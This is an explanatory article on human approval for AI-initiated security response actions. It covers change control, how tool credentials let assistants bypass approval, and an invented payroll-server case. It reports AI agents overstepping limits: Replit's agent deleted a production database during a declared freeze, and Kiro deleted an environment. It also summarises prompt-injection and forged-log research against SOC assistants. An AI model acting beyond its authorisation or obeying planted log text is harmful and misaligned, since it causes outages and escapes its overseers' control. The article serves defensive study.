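# Human approval for AI-initiated response actions in security operations: change control, audit trails and the separation of read and write tools

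## Response actions, the people who approve them, and what an AI assistant adds

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Software vendors now sell SOCs an AI assistant, which analysts can question in ordinary English. The assistant is a language model connected to security tools, some of which only look things up while others carry out response actions. A response action is a command that changes a system to stop an attack, such as cutting a computer off the network or locking a user out. Human approval for AI-initiated response actions means that a person decides whether such a command runs. It builds on the SOC's older division of labour and on change control, the older process by which an IT department requests, assesses, approves, schedules and records changes to live systems.

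*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work of a security operations center (SOC) into detection, analysis and response. Software raises alerts, and junior (Tier 1) analysts separate the real ones from the false. Harder cases go to Tier 2 for investigation, and major incidents go to Tier 3. For the response phase, the paper names endpoint detection and response (EDR) software and orchestration software. EDR software runs on each computer, where it reports suspicious activity and can carry out response actions. Orchestration software runs playbooks, which are prepared sequences of response steps. In Torq's *Workflow Template*, a small playbook that needs no language model, an analyst presses a button, and the software isolates a computer, waits for confirmation and writes the result into the case notes.

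### Six common response actions

| Action | What it interrupts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Host isolation | All of one computer's network traffic except the security tool's own connection, and so every service that the computer provides to others | Release it from the console |
| Account disablement | New sign-ins by one user, and any scheduled job that signs in with the account | Enable the account again |
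| Process kill | One running program, with whatever it held in memory | No undo; somebody has to start the program again |
| File quarantine | Any program that needs the file | Restore the file, with some exceptions |
| Firewall block | Traffic to or from one address | Delete the rule |
| Remote wipe | The whole computer | No undo; rebuild it and restore from a backup, if there is one |

These are the plain cases. The vendors' manuals add complications, and several of them bear on what an approver needs to know.

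Isolation can be reversed with a release button, but the release can fail. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, a computer that reaches the internet through a web proxy might not recover from isolation, and an isolated computer behind a full VPN tunnel can't reach the cloud service that manages it. Microsoft provides a script to release isolated machines that stop responding, but the minimum versions it lists for the script include only Windows 10 and 11, with no server editions. Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, software that hosts several virtual computers on one physical machine, also blocks the traffic of every virtual computer on that server.

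An isolation order can take effect long after somebody gave it, when the reasons for it may have gone. If the computer is offline, Microsoft's service keeps trying for up to three days. According to *Endpoint response actions*, the manual for Elastic's competing product, a pending action expires only after two weeks, and an analyst can't cancel it in the meantime. The manual describes a cancel command only for computers enrolled in Microsoft's product.

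Disabling an account has a different weakness, because a user who is already signed in may keep access for a time. Signed-in users hold tokens, digital passes that applications accept in place of a password. According to Microsoft, a disabled user can't obtain new tokens, but an existing access token works until it expires, by default after one hour, and a browser session can last as long as the application allows. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a countermeasure sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, states that Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked. Microsoft offers a partial remedy, continuous access evaluation, for applications that support it. Its full procedure also has the administrator revoke the tokens that renew a session, disable the user's devices and, where the organisation runs its own directory, reset the password twice. Re-enabling the account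 does not undo these additional steps. MITRE's *Evict*, part of a public catalogue of defensive techniques, distinguishes account locking, which disables an account temporarily, from credential revocation, which permanently deletes the credentials.

Microsoft's console has an undo function for other kinds of mistakes. It covers actions including isolation, quarantine, stopping services and removing scheduled tasks, but not killing a process. Elastic offers a command that suspends a process instead of ending it, which keeps the program's memory in place while someone investigates.

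The quarantine action in Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* does more than move the file. It also stops the running processes and deletes persistent data such as registry keys, on up to 1,000 devices at once. Microsoft says an administrator can restore the file at any time, but also warns that files quarantined as a potential network threat might not be recoverable. The restore command brings back every custom-blocked file that the software quarantined on that device in the last 30 days.

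The closest action to a firewall block in Microsoft's EDR product is "Contain device", which makes the organisation's other managed computers block communication with a suspect one. The name can be confusing because some vendors use "containment" to mean host isolation. The console shows a warning if the target is a network device, because containing a router may disconnect everything behind it.

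A remote wipe through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, resets a device to factory settings and removes data, applications and configuration, unless the administrator picks the option that preserves user data. A variant that continues the wipe after a power cut can leave some devices unable to start. A Help Desk Operator can order a wipe. An organisation can require a second administrator to approve each one, but it has to set up that policy itself.

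In all these manuals, "reversible" describes the command. Releasing a server from isolation restores its network connection within minutes, but it doesn't undo the outage or complete a payment run that failed during it. These lasting effects hardly matter for a laptop, but they are the main consideration when deciding whether to isolate a database that a whole company's payroll depends on.

### Change control

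IT departments have long used change management for commands that may break something. Atlassian's *What is IT change management* describes it as planning, approving and deploying changes with minimal risk and disruption. Typically, a ticket records each request from the first description to the result, and an approver has the authority to allow it. Changes are permitted during a change window, often at night or at a weekend, and prohibited during a change freeze, such as at the close of a financial quarter. An on-call engineer answers calls about a given system outside working hours.

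ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, sorts changes into three types. ServiceNow's *Change types* describes a standard change as low-risk, common and approved in advance. A normal change is scheduled, assessed and authorised each time, according to Metropolitan State University's *Change Enablement*. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for instance to resolve a major incident, so it gets a shortened approval and a review afterwards.

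Isolating a production server counts as a change under change control, but a SOC may want to do it within minutes. Most organisations rely on people who know both change control and incident response to resolve this conflict by phone.

### An invented example: PAY-DB-02

The following invented case recurs throughout and at first involves no AI. At 02:10 on a Saturday, during a quarter-end change freeze, the EDR software raises an alert on PAY-DB-02, the payroll database server. The database service has started a command shell, which has opened a connection to an unfamiliar address outside the company.

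The analyst on the night shift can't tell from the alert whether an intruder or a maintenance script triggered it. She opens a ticket and looks up the server in the configuration management database (CMDB), the organisation's record of its systems, their owners and their importance. The entry lists the payroll team's on-call engineer, and she calls him.

He knows that nobody planned maintenance for tonight, which makes an intruder more likely, and that a payroll job is writing to the database. Neither fact is in the alert. If the network drops halfway through the job, some employees' payments will exist in one system and not in the other, so he stops the job cleanly first. Because of the freeze, they bring in the duty manager, who has authority over emergency changes, and she approves the isolation.

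The analyst now opens the server's page in the console, selects the isolation command, types a comment with the ticket number and confirms. She notes in the ticket the time, the evidence, who approved the action and how to release the server. The change team will review it on Monday.

Clicking to isolate the device was the smallest part of this process. Microsoft's console, for example, requires a suitable role, access to the device, a comment and a confirmation for isolation. The ticket, the phone call and the duty manager's consent happened because people followed a procedure, and only the call brought the engineer's knowledge of the payroll job into the decision.

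### From a question to a tool call

Now give the analyst an assistant, and let her type: is PAY-DB-02 compromised?

The software around the language model sends it her question and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the parameters it needs. The model can reply with text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one named function with given values. The model has no direct access to any system, so the software runs the function with a stored credential and returns the result. The model then makes another call or writes its answer. For this question, it might call one function to list the alerts for PAY-DB-02, then another to fetch its recent network connections, and then summarise both.

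If the list also includes a function that isolates a device, a call to it looks much like a call to the other two, with a function name and the name of a server. The first two functions are read tools, which only return information, and the third is a write tool, which changes the state of a system. The form of the call does not show that isolating the server could cause an outage.

The tools usually come from several products. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which a server offers tools to AI assistants, so that one assistant can use the EDR console, the ticket system and the identity directory without a custom connector for each. In *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, a post for the security vendor Splunk, Baez traces the chain from the human to the AI agent (an assistant that chooses its own steps), to the MCP client, to the MCP server, to the enterprise tool, and on to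 the business action. He argues that a security team that looks only at the last links sees a transaction but misses who or what started it. He also says that MCP doesn't create trust by itself; identity, permissions, approvals and audit trails have to do that. Splunk sells software for monitoring such activity, which is a reason to read his remedies with some care, though his description of the chain doesn't depend on that commercial interest.

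### Answering, recommending, acting after approval, acting alone

An assistant with these parts can work in four ways. It can answer a question. It can recommend an action and leave a person to carry it out. It can prepare an action and run it once a person approves, which is called having a human in the loop. Or it can act alone, usually with a person "on the loop" who watches and can stop or undo what it does. Products in 2026 offer all four, though rarely in one component and not always using a language model as the main part.

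An AI assistant's most ordinary job is answering questions. Elastic's *Streamlining the Security Analyst Experience* describes an analyst asking a built-in agent which priority alerts from the last 30 days to review. The product also recommends next steps, which it attaches to a case and assigns to team members. It can act on request too. An analyst can open a case and notify a team by typing a sentence, and Elastic says that a single workflow action can isolate a host while the investigation continues. This makes it hard to separate the request from the approval, since one sentence from the analyst may have to serve as both, with no ticket or phone call in between.

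Microsoft separates the two more clearly. Its automated investigations can queue a proposed action until someone with the right permission selects Approve or Reject. Baez sketches the same pattern for an agent that works over MCP. The agent collects sign-in history, endpoint activity and threat intelligence, presents a conclusion and waits for the analyst to approve the response. Baez is illustrating how a product could work and reports no deployment. He expects organisations to drop individual approval for some lower-risk actions over time, but others, such as disabling a privileged account, may always need it.

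Security software could act without human approval before AI assistants were introduced. Elastic's *Automated response actions* describes how a detection rule can isolate a host whenever an event matches the rule, and warns that this can block critical business processes. Newer software makes more decisions before it acts. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender products, combines signals from devices, accounts and email into one incident, decides which assets the attacker controls, and then disables accounts or cuts off devices. Microsoft describes it as a collection of purpose-built models, including small language models, so it is not a chat assistant. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reported that the company added automatic isolation as a preview in May 2026, for end-user workstations only and with a time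 limit. PAY-DB-02 would not be covered because it is a server.

The argument for letting software act alone is that it responds faster. Microsoft gives the example of QNET, a direct-selling company, where software isolated a compromised computer 128 seconds after the first detection, without an analyst. According to the published timeline, it took 102 seconds to reach the decision and 26 to carry it out. Microsoft suggests that waiting for an analyst could have given the attacker time to steal credentials and establish lasting access. That is plausible, but this is one incident that the vendor picked, and nobody can know how it would have gone with a human approver.

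Microsoft also says it keeps the confidence level for containment actions at 99% or higher, where confidence means precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. Even taken at face value, that allows up to one wrong action in a hundred. The figure is based on Microsoft's own data and classification of incidents, and it doesn't account for what a wrong action interrupts. Microsoft points out that the security team can undo every automatic action, which is true of the command in the sense described above.

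Product labels are a poor guide to which of the four modes a customer has switched on. In Microsoft's settings, attack disruption can still act without manual approval on a device group set to the "Semi" automation level. Elastic describes a workflow that can run automatically from triage to host isolation, and says it gives the analyst "in the loop" a finished case. By the definitions used here, that analyst is on the loop, because the host is already off the network when the case arrives.

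In guidance from May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells organisations to require human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions, and to limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. These permitted autonomous actions come close to the definition of a standard change. Isolating an ordinary office laptop for an hour could qualify if somebody with authority had approved that type of action beforehand, but isolating PAY-DB-02 in the middle of a payroll job, during a freeze, could not.

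## How an assistant's command can skip the ticket, the change window and the on-call engineer

The freeze would not stop the isolation command from running. An organisation usually keeps its approvals in written procedures, in the ticket system and sometimes in the console that analysts use. An assistant may bypass all of these by sending its command straight to the EDR product's programming interface (API), which lets other software control the product. The API checks the credential that comes with the request. If the credential carries the right permission, the EDR product disconnects the server from the network, even if nobody opened a ticket or phoned the payroll team.

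### What an isolation request contains

Microsoft publishes the format of the request that isolates a device in Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product. The address of the request includes the device's ID, and a header carries the caller's access token. The body has two fields. Microsoft's own example fills them in like this:

```
{
  "Comment": "Isolate machine due to alert 1234",
  "IsolationType": "Full"
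}
```

The isolation request has two fields, and Microsoft marks only the comment as required. The comment is free text, so it can hold a ticket number or just a vague remark about an alert. The other field sets the type of isolation, such as whether a few applications keep their connection. The credential needs only the Machine.Isolate permission. The request has no field for a ticket or an approver, and Microsoft's description of it mentions no change window.

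According to Microsoft, releasing a device from isolation requires the same permission as isolating it and, again, only a comment. A program that can isolate a server can therefore also put a compromised one back on the network.

The service's record of each action has more fields. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists the requestor's identity, the user or application that submitted the action, the comment, and an "externalID" that a customer can use to link the action to another system. That last field could hold a ticket number, although the instructions for the isolation request don't list it among the fields a caller can send. The record also has a field for the person who cancels an action, but none for the person who approves it.

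Competing products require even less. Elastic's *Isolate an endpoint* requires only a list of computers, up to 250 per request. The caller can add case numbers, but these only determine where the software logs the action. CrowdStrike's *host_contain*, a module for automation scripts, takes a list of computers and a switch that is on by default, so naming a computer is enough to isolate it. The credential needs write access to hosts, a permission that CrowdStrike calls an API scope. Neither vendor lists a field for an approver.

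This design is reasonable because an EDR vendor doesn't know its customers' change calendars, and a SOC under attack doesn't want its isolation command to fail because of a missing form. Still, an API can enforce approval. In Microsoft Intune, the optional second-administrator approval for remote wipes can also cover requests from scripts. A script that tries to change a protected resource gets a refusal and a code. The request succeeds only if the script sends it again with the code after a second administrator has approved it in the console. Applications can't approve requests. Microsoft says the rule previously covered only administrators who were signed in themselves, so scripts could bypass it. The feature protects Intune's resources, and the instructions for Defender's isolation request don't describe a similar approval step.

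### Routes around the approval

**A shared service credential with standing rights.** A program can sign in to Defender's API on behalf of a user or, as Microsoft recommends, as an application with no user present. An administrator registers the application, grants it permissions such as reading alerts and isolating machines, and creates a secret. According to Microsoft, the program exchanges this secret for an access token that works for more than one request. The rights are "standing" because they exist whether or not there is an incident. The administrator approved them months earlier for the software in general, not for action on a particular server.

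MenkW's *Defender-MCP*, a community-built MCP server, gives an assistant about 45 tools for Defender, from listing alerts to isolating machines, all using one client secret. The setup instructions include the isolation permission with the read permissions, so a team that followed them just to ask questions about its alerts would also give its assistant the means to take a server offline. Some chat applications ask the user to confirm a tool call, but that confirmation is not passed to Defender's API.

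**An assistant can have more rights than the person asking.** When a token comes from a user's own sign-in, Microsoft requires the user to have a role with the "Active remediation actions" permission and access to the device. It states these conditions only for user tokens. A junior analyst who can't isolate a payroll server from her own console might get it done by asking an assistant that runs as an application. Programmers call this the confused deputy problem. A program with wide rights acts for somebody with narrower ones, and the system receiving the request can identify only the program.

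**A playbook may leave approval to an earlier step.** Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* is a ready-made playbook that takes a device ID, an IP address or a host name and isolates that device. Its component list includes no approval or ticket step. Cisco's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes a similar workflow, which builds the request, sends it and checks whether it succeeded. Both look like building blocks, which can reasonably stay simple when a longer playbook or an analyst settles approval beforehand. But if somebody gives such a block to an assistant as a standalone tool, the earlier step is gone and the block cannot detect that it is missing.

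Such blocks also exist outside the SOC. Ping Identity's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Connector* adds the isolation command to automated flows in an identity product, again with one stored secret. It can also release a device or remove it from Defender's monitoring. A SOC that reviews only its own playbooks could miss the connector.

**A general-purpose tool can reach the same interface.** An organisation might leave the isolation function off the assistant's list but include a tool that can send any web request. Cisco's workflow can run through a plain web address and an access token instead of the vendor's integration, so an assistant with that tool could run it if it obtained a token. A tool that runs scripts is harder still to restrict. Defender's live response feature can run a script on a device. A script that switched off the server's network card would have much the same effect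 as isolation, without any isolation request. It would also cut the security tool's own connection, so the release button would no longer work.

**Routine use of the emergency exemption.** SOCs need an emergency procedure, but most of their work is urgent. If a team files every response action as an emergency, the change freeze no longer restricts the SOC, and the only real check left is the review afterwards. An assistant could make this habit worse because it can fill in the emergency form with a fluent justification in a second or two. This argument is based on incentives, and it is hard to say how often this happens.

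Intune's approval feature has a comparable exemption. If an organisation can't update a script straight away, an administrator can exclude the script's application from the approval rule. A second administrator has to agree to the exclusion, but afterwards the application's requests go through without individual approval.

Suppose a team sets a quarter-end freeze only by adding a sentence to the assistant's standing instructions that forbids changes to production systems. The model reads that sentence along with the question and the tool results, and will probably comply most of the time, but the EDR interface never receives it. If the model makes a mistake, or follows contrary instructions that an attacker planted in the data it reads (prompt injection), its credential still works as it did before the freeze.

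### PAY-DB-02 by two of these routes

Now the assistant in the Saturday night example has an application credential that includes the isolation permission. The analyst asks whether PAY-DB-02 is compromised. The assistant looks up the alert and the server's recent connections and answers that it probably is. She types "can you stop it?", meaning to ask what the options are. The assistant treats the question as an order and sends the isolation request with a comment about a suspicious command shell.

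The request succeeds because the token is valid and the comment field contains text. The analyst has no access to the payroll servers in the console, but the request doesn't use her account. The database loses its network connection while the payroll job is still writing to it. The on-call engineer could have stopped the job cleanly first, but finds out about the isolation only when the job fails. The duty manager hasn't heard about it either, and no software in the chain checked the calendar where the freeze is recorded.

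Now suppose the organisation was more careful and gave the assistant no isolation tool, only one that starts playbooks. One playbook isolates servers. A colleague wrote it two years ago for analysts to use after phoning the system's owner, but he put that condition on a wiki page instead of in the playbook. The assistant picks the playbook by its name and passes it the server's name. The playbook isolates PAY-DB-02, though nobody has phoned the owner. It then adds its usual line to the ticket, "Host isolated after owner approval", because its author assumed that analysts would already have that approval.

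The outage is the same in both cases, but the second leaves a worse record because it says the owner agreed, so the change team reading it on Monday has no particular reason to ask him.

### The Replit database, July 2025

Two incidents from software development show AI agents getting past this kind of rule on live systems. On Replit, people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it in July 2025 and documented the experiment in public posts. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that Lemkin had declared.

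The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent. A press report reposted on a Spanish university blog as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Lemkin told the agent to "freeze" the code and came back to find the data gone. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes before implementing them. None of these accounts mentions a technical lock that took effect with the freeze, and the agent could still write to the database.

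Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that NDTV reproduced that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He called this unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its system for restoring data, and build a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. The separation and the planning mode both limit what the agent can reach instead of relying on better-worded instructions, which suggests that Replit also saw the agent's access as a large part of the problem.

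The agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which the press emphasized, deserves little weight. A language model will produce a plausible account of an error when asked for one, and this agent's statement that Lemkin couldn't restore the data was also wrong, since he then restored it by hand.

### The Kiro outage, December 2025

The other incident took place inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and the parties disagree about its cause. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a system that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. The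 newspaper said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would.

Amazon rejects that description. In a published statement, it attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. After the event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

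Both sides accept that AI tools were involved, since Amazon called their involvement a coincidence, and both describe permissions that were too wide. Peer review is a sensible response to an access mistake whatever tool the engineer was using, so The Decoder seems too harsh when it says that introducing it late fits poorly with Amazon's explanation of user error. Amazon's point that the same role could have caused trouble with any tool is also fair. Neither account shows whether an engineer with those permissions, working by hand, would have chosen to delete the whole environment.

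By default, Kiro requests authorisation from the person using it. That may catch a misunderstanding between the user and the tool, but unlike the call to the payroll engineer, it doesn't bring in anyone who knows something the user doesn't.

Fortune (2026) reported in March on a later set of incidents at Amazon. The company said that only one of them had involved AI and that AI was not the cause. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but according to CNBC, someone deleted that reference before the meeting they were prepared for.

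### What carries over to a SOC

The Replit incident and the Kiro outage both happened outside a SOC, and they differ from SOC work in important ways. A coding agent has to change things to be useful, whereas an assistant that only looks things up can still be useful to an analyst. Lemkin was running an experiment and had no change team to bypass. Deleting a database is also more drastic than isolating a server, since someone can release the server later.

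Lemkin had declared a freeze, and AWS normally required a second approval for changes of that kind, but in both cases the agent had enough access to act anyway. The isolation requests described above leave the same gap between rule and access. This gives a SOC good reason to expect the problem, but it is an inference from how the interfaces work and from two related cases, not from a documented SOC incident.

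*Intelligent Incident Response using Response MCP* presents an MCP server with more than 20 response actions for Microsoft's security products and demonstrates it on an attack against a database server. The user types "Respond to this incident autonomously". The agent then quarantines four files, disables an administrator's account and restricts the database server to programs signed by Microsoft, all without further approval. The page gives the time to remediation as 47 seconds.

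The agent does not isolate the server. Its stated reason is that this is a database server and full isolation would immediately disrupt the business, which is roughly the reason an on-call engineer would have given. But the agent had access to the isolation tool and to another that isolates up to 100 devices at once, and the page describes no rule outside the model that would have blocked either. Restricting the server to Microsoft-signed programs is also risky. It may well keep the database software running, as the agent's explanation states, but on PAY-DB-02 it could still stop the payroll job if the program that runs the job comes from another company.

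## Why an assistant proposes the wrong action

Wide permissions do damage when an assistant proposes a wrong action, which can happen in four ways. The model can produce a false statement. It can have correct evidence but no information about what the business is doing that night. The asset records it uses can be wrong. Or an attacker can write part of its input. On PAY-DB-02, any of these could lead to the same proposal to isolate the server, with much the same confident explanation.

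### A false claim

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that nothing in their input supports. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that wrongly classifies a Microsoft update server as malicious and blocks its address at the firewall, which stops a whole company from receiving patches.

In the payroll case, the alert contains an unfamiliar outside address. The assistant writes that the address belongs to a known ransomware group, although it never looked the address up and no tool result mentions such a group. Incident reports that begin this way often go on to name an attacker, so the model is likely to do the same. The rest of its summary is accurate, but its recommendation to isolate the server is based on the invented claim.

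If an assistant invents evidence that a server is compromised, and the server really is compromised, its recommendation will be right and the invention may go unnoticed. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, points out that success at a task doesn't show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully.

A model can also act wrongly on a genuine log. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as assistants for repairing cloud systems and included ten harmless records as a control. Some were reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved, with the repair steps written out. When the prompt allowed fixes, Llama 3.3 70B issued a command that Shah's software classed as dangerous in 22 of 50 trials. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 9, and three other models never did. The software intercepted the commands, so none ran. It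 identified dangerous commands by text patterns that Shah hadn't validated, and some of the commands it flagged may have been sensible repairs. When the prompt told the models to report and not to fix anything, none of the eight issued a flagged command on these records.

### Correct evidence without the business context

A backup job can look like data theft because it reads large numbers of files at night, through an account with wide rights, and copies them to another machine. Suppose the payroll team had booked such a backup for Saturday with a new supplier. The supplier's script starts a command shell on PAY-DB-02 and connects to the supplier's storage, at an address the EDR software hasn't seen before. The assistant reports this activity correctly and proposes isolation. Only the booking in the change calendar, or the engineer who made it, would explain the activity. Addington describes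 a similar failure, in which an agent sees a busy processor, overlooks the maintenance window and kills the backup process, losing data.

Models also tend to act before they have checked the system they are about to cut off. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. In each incident, an attacker advanced from a phishing email towards stealing data over 15 steps, while the model could search logs, isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Barnes reports.

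| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action (of 40) | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong, as a share of the incidents in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also took roughly four wrong actions against healthy targets for every ten right ones. Depending on the model, only 38 to 54% of containment actions came after the model had fetched trusted evidence about the target.

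Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with better judgement because it waited until about step 11 on average to act, while GPT-5.2 acted at about step 4. But the last column suggests that Sonnet made fewer mistakes in total mostly because it contained nothing in 15 incidents. When it did act, it made a mistake about as often as the others.

All four models acted against too many targets, but these figures are not error rates for a real SOC. The incidents all follow one attack pattern, and no human analysts worked through them for comparison. The prompt also listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to act.

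### Wrong asset records

Suppose PAY-DB-02 began as a test copy, and the payroll team moved the live system onto it in August without updating the CMDB, which still lists it as a test server of low importance. Weeks later, the assistant reads the entry correctly and proposes isolating the server as a low-risk step. The proposal is wrong because the payroll team didn't update the entry.

*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) shows how much can depend on such records. In its worked example, a finance employee's account requests access to a finance database server it has never used. A language model suggests three explanations. Another part of the system then rejects the harmless one, a misconfiguration, because it finds no service or task associated with the account. The system would reject that explanation even if somebody had set up such a task last week and forgotten to record it.

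The system then ranks possible responses with a formula:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Isolating the employee's workstation scores 0.92 for containment and 0.15 for impact, for an overall score of 0.599. Disabling the account comes second with 0.498. If the true impact of isolation were above about 0.49, disabling the account would rank first, but the formula would not show that 0.15 was out of date. Roy and Singh demonstrated their prototype on one such incident in an artificial network of 50 machines, so the case illustrates how the ranking depends on records but doesn't measure how often those records lead to the wrong choice. Addington's Agent-Lock, which checks an agent's proposals against asset records, also assumes that the most critical systems are labelled correctly, and Addington leaves tests with stale records for future work.

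### Instructions planted in security data

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but the attacker doesn't need access to the assistant or a valid password. Every web browser sends a string that identifies it, and an attacker can replace that string with a sentence meant for an AI model. The web server then logs the string, since investigators may want it, and a collector copies the log to the SOC's central store, all as designed.

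Later the analyst asks whether the server is compromised. The assistant calls its search function, and the result contains the attacker's sentence among the genuine entries. The software sends this result to the model along with the standing instructions and the analyst's question. This combined text is the model's context, which is all it has to work from when it writes the answer. An email subject can reach the context through a mail log, and the user name in a failed login can reach it through a security log.

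In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues study this route in IT operations, where agents diagnose and repair faults. The attacker sends requests that cause errors, because applications tend to log the input that led to an error. Enough errors also trigger an alert, which prompts the agent to read the logs.

The comparable attack on databases, SQL injection, has a reliable remedy because programmers can send the command and the data separately. A language model receives both in a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Developers can put markers around the log entries and tell the model to treat the contents as data, but the markers and the warning are tokens in that same sequence. Training makes the model more likely to treat the entries as data, though it can't guarantee this.

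The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models don't enforce a security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the warning that prompt injection may never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection. The Record quotes the agency's view that detection and special training only overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one.

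LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a demonstration similar to the payroll example. A consultant at the security company attempted a Windows login that was bound to fail, putting instructions for an AI model in the user name and domain fields. The log recorded the real name of the computer used, but the model's summary named a workstation called PAYROLL, gave a false network address to match, and advised the analyst to investigate that address. The company doesn't name the models or report how many attempts failed, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work. Attackers have already tried related tricks. Slides from a 2026 Black Hat conference talk describe malware that contained text telling an AI system to report no malware.

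### How often planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 120 malicious log entries per condition. A plain order to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious entry harmless. A note that falsely claimed to come from a SOC administrator succeeded for 68% of entries when the model had no defences, and for 15% when the software marked the log fields as untrusted data.

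Summaries were more vulnerable than labels. Planted text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict corrupted 96% of summaries without defences and 38% when the software restricted the model to templated answers. When the model was asked to recommend a remedy, planted text led it to advise against acting in up to 39% of cases. The entries were synthetic and the model couldn't call tools, so these rates may not hold for a larger assistant with tools.

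Shah gave the models tools, planted 32 commands in cloud records and ran five trials of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in slightly more than half. Some models noticed the attack and still did something dangerous. Sonnet flagged an injection in 115 of 160 trials, but in 31 trials it issued a dangerous command of its own, something it never did with the harmless records. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 16% of the attack trials and 18% of the harmless ones, so planted text can't fully explain its errors.

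Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and steered the agent to the attacker's remedy in 90% of them. Their planted text gave a believable but false cause for the fault and a matching repair. Ten standard injection phrases from public sources all failed in the configuration that had been easiest to attack. Barnes found the same pattern in simulated incidents, where crude orders worked in 0 to 7% of cases, depending on the model, and text that fitted the incident worked in 15 to 25%. A SOC that tests its assistant only with well-known phrases will therefore learn very little from a good result.

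Filters have the same weakness. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted commands and Google's caught none, although both caught the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Pasquini and colleagues stopped all of their own attacks with software that replaces any text an outsider can write with a neutral label before the agent reads it. They argue that such text contributes little to repairing a faulty application. That may well be true, but a SOC often can't discard the text, because a strange browser string or requested address may be the main evidence of an attack.

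None of these rates comes from a working SOC, and most of the models now have successors. Seymour describes tests on a real enterprise pipeline in *Poisoning the SOC*, but the published abstract gives no figures.

### Forged evidence that gets a healthy server isolated

An attacker may trick the assistant into proposing an isolation because the isolation would do the damage they want. Suppose somebody wants payroll to fail at the end of the quarter but has no access to the payroll server, PAY-DB-02. They control an office laptop and use it to create records in which PAY-DB-02 appears to be attacking other machines. The assistant connects these records and proposes isolating the server. The duty manager sees a serious alert with a coherent explanation and approves the isolation. The SOC then causes the payroll outage by running an authorised command.

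Forged logs can mislead people as well as AI assistants. But an assistant that proposes isolation within seconds leaves people less time to question the evidence, and one that acts without approval leaves them none. Barnes expects attackers to exploit agents that act too quickly this way, and Addington's tests include five cases in which spoofed logs implicate internal machines, but neither describes a real incident.

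*HunterAgent* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs attacks from logs. Its tests assume an attacker who knows how the system works and can add false records of network connections. When these made up 5% of a machine's daily connection records, the share of the system's findings that were correct fell from 90.4% to 81.7%. Its recall, the share of the real attack that it found, fell only from 81.5% to 80.4%. The system still found the intruder, but it also included more connections that had never happened. In a SOC, an error of this kind could put a healthy server on the list for isolation.

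### What a second look can catch

A reviewer who rereads the assistant's evidence will catch some of these errors and repeat others.

| Error | What rereading the same evidence shows | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| False claim by the model | No source for the claim | The tool results |
| Missing business context | The same facts, all correct | The change calendar or the system's owner |
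| Wrong asset record | The same wrong entry | The owner, or live traffic showing who uses the server |
| Planted text that distorts a summary | The true details, if the reviewer opens the original log | The original log |
| Forged records | The same false records | A source that the attacker couldn't write to |

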